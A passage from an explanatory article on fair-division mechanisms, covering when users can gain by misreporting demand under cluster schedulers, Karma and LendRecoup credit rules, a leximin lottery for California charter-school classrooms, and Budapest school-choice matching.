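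That scheduler calculates shares per job, not per person. If three identical jobs compete and one person submitted two of them, that person gets two thirds of the cluster unless some other limit applies. The truthfulness proof covers false reports about what a task needs, but here the user gains by submitting more jobs, each of which counts as a member of the group.

*Precomputed Dominant Resource Fairness* (2025) describes another weakness, which is that users can get more resources than they should by inflating their demands. The proof does not rule this out because it concerns the number of tasks a user can run, not the resources they hold. In the earlier example, Ada could raise her allocation from 3 processors to 4.5 by overstating her needs, though she would then run fewer tasks. The proof also does not apply to real schedulers, because they allocate whole tasks. The paper proposes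 a faster approximation that favours small requests, which gives users a reason to ask for no more than they need.

### When demand changes over time

The proofs also assume that each member's needs stay the same. In *Karma*, Vuppalapati, Fikioris and colleagues (2023) examined records from Google and from Snowflake, a database company. For 40 to 70 per cent of users, the standard deviation of their demand was at least half its average.

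If a planner applies the max-min rule only once, to the first period's reports, users have a reason to lie. In one example, three users share 6 units for five periods. User C needs 1 unit at first and more later. If C reports honestly, C gets 1 unit in each period and can use 3 of them in total. If C claims to need 2 from the start, C can use 5.

The planner can avoid this by applying the rule afresh in every period. Members then have no reason to misreport, but the rule ignores what happened in earlier periods. *Credit Fairness* (Zahedi and Freeman, 2026) illustrates the effect with three members who each contribute one unit per round and each want six units in total over three rounds.

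| | Demand by round | Max-min in each round | Max-min on running totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 2, 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5, 1 (total 4) | 1.5, 1.5, 0 (total 3) |
| Member 2 | 2, 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5, 1 (total 4) | 1.5, 1.5, 0 (total 3) |
| Member 3 | 0, 0, 6 | 0, 0, 1 (total 1) | 0, 0, 3 (total 3) |

Member 3 lent their unit to the others twice and got nothing back. The rule in the last column fixes this by maximising the smallest total so far, but then a member can gain by asking for less than they want. In an example adapted from Vuppalapati and colleagues, each round has 8 units. Member 1 wants all 8 in every round, member 2 in rounds 1 and 3, and member 3 in round 2.

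- If member 1 is honest, they get 4, then 2, then 3, a total of 9.
- If member 1 claims to need nothing in round 1, they get 0, then 4, then 6, a total of 10.

Member 1 looks poor after the first round, so the planner favours them in the next two. Lying helps member 1 only if they can predict what the others will want. In the original four-user version, different later demands would cut the liar's total to a third of what they would have received by reporting honestly. Freeman, Zahedi and colleagues had already shown in 2018 that max-min rules for changing demand fail to guarantee members their entitlements, fail to guarantee truthfulness, or both.

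Karma is a variant in which users earn credits when others borrow their spare units and spend credits to borrow units themselves. The planner serves the users with the most credits first. Vuppalapati and colleagues prove that in the version without a guaranteed minimum, users never gain by overstating demand. Understating it can raise a user's total by a factor of at most 1.5, and only if the user knows everyone's future demands.

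Karma was tested on a shared memory cache, using the demands of 100 Snowflake users over 15 minutes. Under max-min in each period, the best-off user received four times the allocation of the worst-off. Karma reduced the ratio to 1.5, and both rules used about 95 per cent of the memory. Under Karma, users who always asked for at least their fair share, even when they needed less, had 1.17 to 1.6 times as much of their demand met once they became honest. The experimenters built this over-reporting into the test, so the result shows that these users would have gained from honesty, but not how Snowflake's customers would behave.

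Zahedi and Freeman prove that no rule can be truthful and fair over time while also treating members alike and wasting nothing. Their fairness condition, *credit fairness*, gives members who lent resources priority in getting them back. The proof uses three members, who each contribute one unit per round over five rounds.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
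| Member 1's demand | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | |
| Member 2's demand | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | |
| Member 3's demand | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | |
| Member 1 gets, if honest | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Member 1 gets, after claiming 0 in round 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4.5 |

Member 1 becomes a lender by giving up a unit in round 1. In round 2 they split the spare unit with member 3, who would otherwise have had the only claim to it. In round 5 member 1 has enough credit to take everything.

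Zahedi and Freeman also propose a rule, LendRecoup, that meets the fairness condition and wastes nothing. A member cannot gain in the current round by lying in that round, although the lie may still benefit them later. Zahedi and Freeman compared LendRecoup with the other rules by simulating 50 users over 500 rounds, with demands from Google's records for May 2011. Each user contributed a share equal to their average demand.

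| Rule | Truthful | Users worse off than if they had kept their own share | Worst-off user's total per unit contributed, as a fraction of the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min in each round | Yes | 0% | 0.08 |
| Max-min on running totals | No | 35.8% | 0.42 |
| Karma | No | 36.5% | 0.41 |
| LendRecoup | No | 0% | 0.26 |

The truthful rule does worst in the last column, but the column overstates its disadvantage because some users have low demand in most rounds and would get little under any rule. If we instead measure each user's total against what they would have had alone, the worst-off user gets 0.83 to 0.87 of the median under all four rules. All the simulated users reported the recorded demands, so the table excludes any losses from lying under the three rules that reward it.

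### Spare classrooms in California

California's Proposition 39 gives charter schools a legal right to a fair share of space in public school buildings, but it does not define "fairly". In May 2014 an official who had to allocate a large school district's unused classrooms asked for a provably fair method. Kurokawa and colleagues proposed the leximin lottery.

The proposal treats a charter school's preferences as binary, so a school either gets all its rooms in one building it accepts or counts as getting nothing. This was close to existing practice. The district's form already asked schools to describe the sites or areas they wanted, and schools had always declined offers that split them between buildings.

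After a lie, a school's chance of success as the planner sees it is therefore at least as high as its true chance. Kurokawa and colleagues use this to prove that leximin is group-truthful here:

1. Suppose some schools lie and all gain. Among all the schools that gain, honest or not, take the one with the lowest chance under honest reports, and call it the winner.
2. The honest allocation was leximin, so the winner could gain only at the expense of a school whose honest chance was no higher than the winner's. Among these losers, take the one with the lowest chance after the lie.
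3. Every liar now has a higher chance than this loser, even by its false report. So the schools at or below the loser's new level are all honest.
4. None of those schools did worse under the honest allocation, because a school that did would have gained from the lie while starting below the winner. The loser itself did strictly better.
5. The planner could therefore have raised the lowest chances by mixing in a little of the honest allocation. Leximin would have done so, which is a contradiction.

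The guarantee depends on schools being indifferent between the buildings they accept. Suppose two buildings have one free room each. School 1 values the first building at 1 and the second at 0.4, and school 2 accepts only the first. If school 1 lists both, it always gets the second building, worth 0.4. If it lists only the first, each school gets that building half the time, which is worth 0.5 to school 1. The room in the second building then goes unused, and school 2's chance of getting a room falls from 1 to 1/2.

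Leximin could in principle leave many rooms unused. Kurokawa and colleagues prove only that, on average over the lottery, it fills at least a quarter as many rooms as the best possible allocation. In simulations based on the district's past data, it averaged at least 98 per cent of the maximum possible for both schools placed and rooms filled. With 300 charter schools, more than any American district has, the computation took a few minutes on average.

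The district was to evaluate the method and might then replace its manual system. Kurokawa and colleagues give the district a pseudonym because the details are confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether later allocations followed the lottery. The 98 per cent figures come from simulated requests, so they do not show whether real schools would list every building they could accept.

### School places in Budapest

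For school admissions, researchers have the real preference lists of thousands of students. Ortega and Klein (2022), in *The Cost of Strategy-Proofness in School Choice*, used lists that 10,131 students submitted for 244 secondary schools in Budapest in 2015. They compared three main methods:

- *Deferred acceptance*, which Hungary uses. Students apply to their favourite school, each school provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest priority, and the others apply to their next choice. This method is truthful for students.
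- *Top trading cycles*, in which students in effect trade their priorities at different schools. This is also truthful.
- The *rank-minimising* method, which ignores priorities and makes the average rank of students' schools on their own lists as low as possible. This is not truthful.

| | Rank-minimising | Top trading cycles | Deferred acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rank of the school assigned | 1.48 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
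| Worst rank | 5.72 | 14 | 13 |
| Students without a place | 2,559 | 2,508 | 2,704 |
| Students who lose a place they prefer to someone with lower priority | 46% | 45% | 0% |

The worst rank for the rank-minimising method is not a whole number because it is an average over 30 assignments that tie for the lowest average rank. Ortega and Klein take the worst rank as their measure of inequality, following Rawls, and by that standard the method that ignores incentives wins easily. But it isn't a max-min rule. Four students and four schools with one place each show the difference:

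| | First choice | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | A | B | C | D |
| Student 2 | B | C | A | D |
| Student 3 | C | D | A | B |
| Student 4 | A | B | D | C |

The lowest possible average rank is 1.5, reached by giving the first three students their first choices and student 4 school D, a third choice. A max-min planner would give student 1 school B, student 2 school C, student 3 school D and student 4 school A. The average rises to 1.75, but nobody does worse than their second choice. The rank-minimising method usually treats the worst-placed student well because a fourteenth choice adds 14 to the total, but it will give one student a bad place if the others gain enough.

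In the same example, a student can gain by lying. If student 4 swaps C and D, claiming that D is the last choice, six assignments tie for the lowest total. If the planner picks one at random, student 4 gets A half the time and each of the other schools one time in six. The average true rank of student 4's school improves from 3 to 2, but student 4 risks ending up at C, the true last choice.

When Ortega and Klein let 20 to 80 per cent of the students who could gain by misreporting do so, the distribution of ranks hardly changed. Those who misreported moved up by one or two places and pushed others down by about as much. Ortega and Klein argue that students may not bother, because the gains are small and misreporting can leave them worse off.

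Truthfulness accounts for only part of the gap in the table, because deferred acceptance also protects students' priorities, as the last row shows, and the rank-minimising method does not have to. The worst rank also excludes the 2,500 or more students whom each method leaves without a place, who are arguably the worst off. Ranks are only a rough guide to welfare, since one student's fifth choice may be almost as good as their first and another's may be two hours away.

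A true leximin rule would need the students' values, not only their rankings, and could be very hard to compute. In *On Achieving Fairness and Stability in Many-to-One Matchings*, Narang, Biswas and Narahari (2020) study leximin for college places when the group includes the colleges as well as the students. They require that no student and college prefer each other to their assigned partners. They give fast algorithms for the case where all students rank the colleges in the same order and all colleges rank the students in the same order. They prove that the general problem is NP-hard, so a fast method is unlikely to exist.

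The Budapest study also treats the submitted lists as the students' true preferences, on the grounds that deferred acceptance gives students no reason to lie. But Ortega and Klein cite a laboratory experiment in which only about 40 per cent of participants reported truthfully under deferred acceptance, compared with 70 per cent under a modified version in which lying can help. If Budapest's students behaved similarly, many of the lists would not show what they really wanted.
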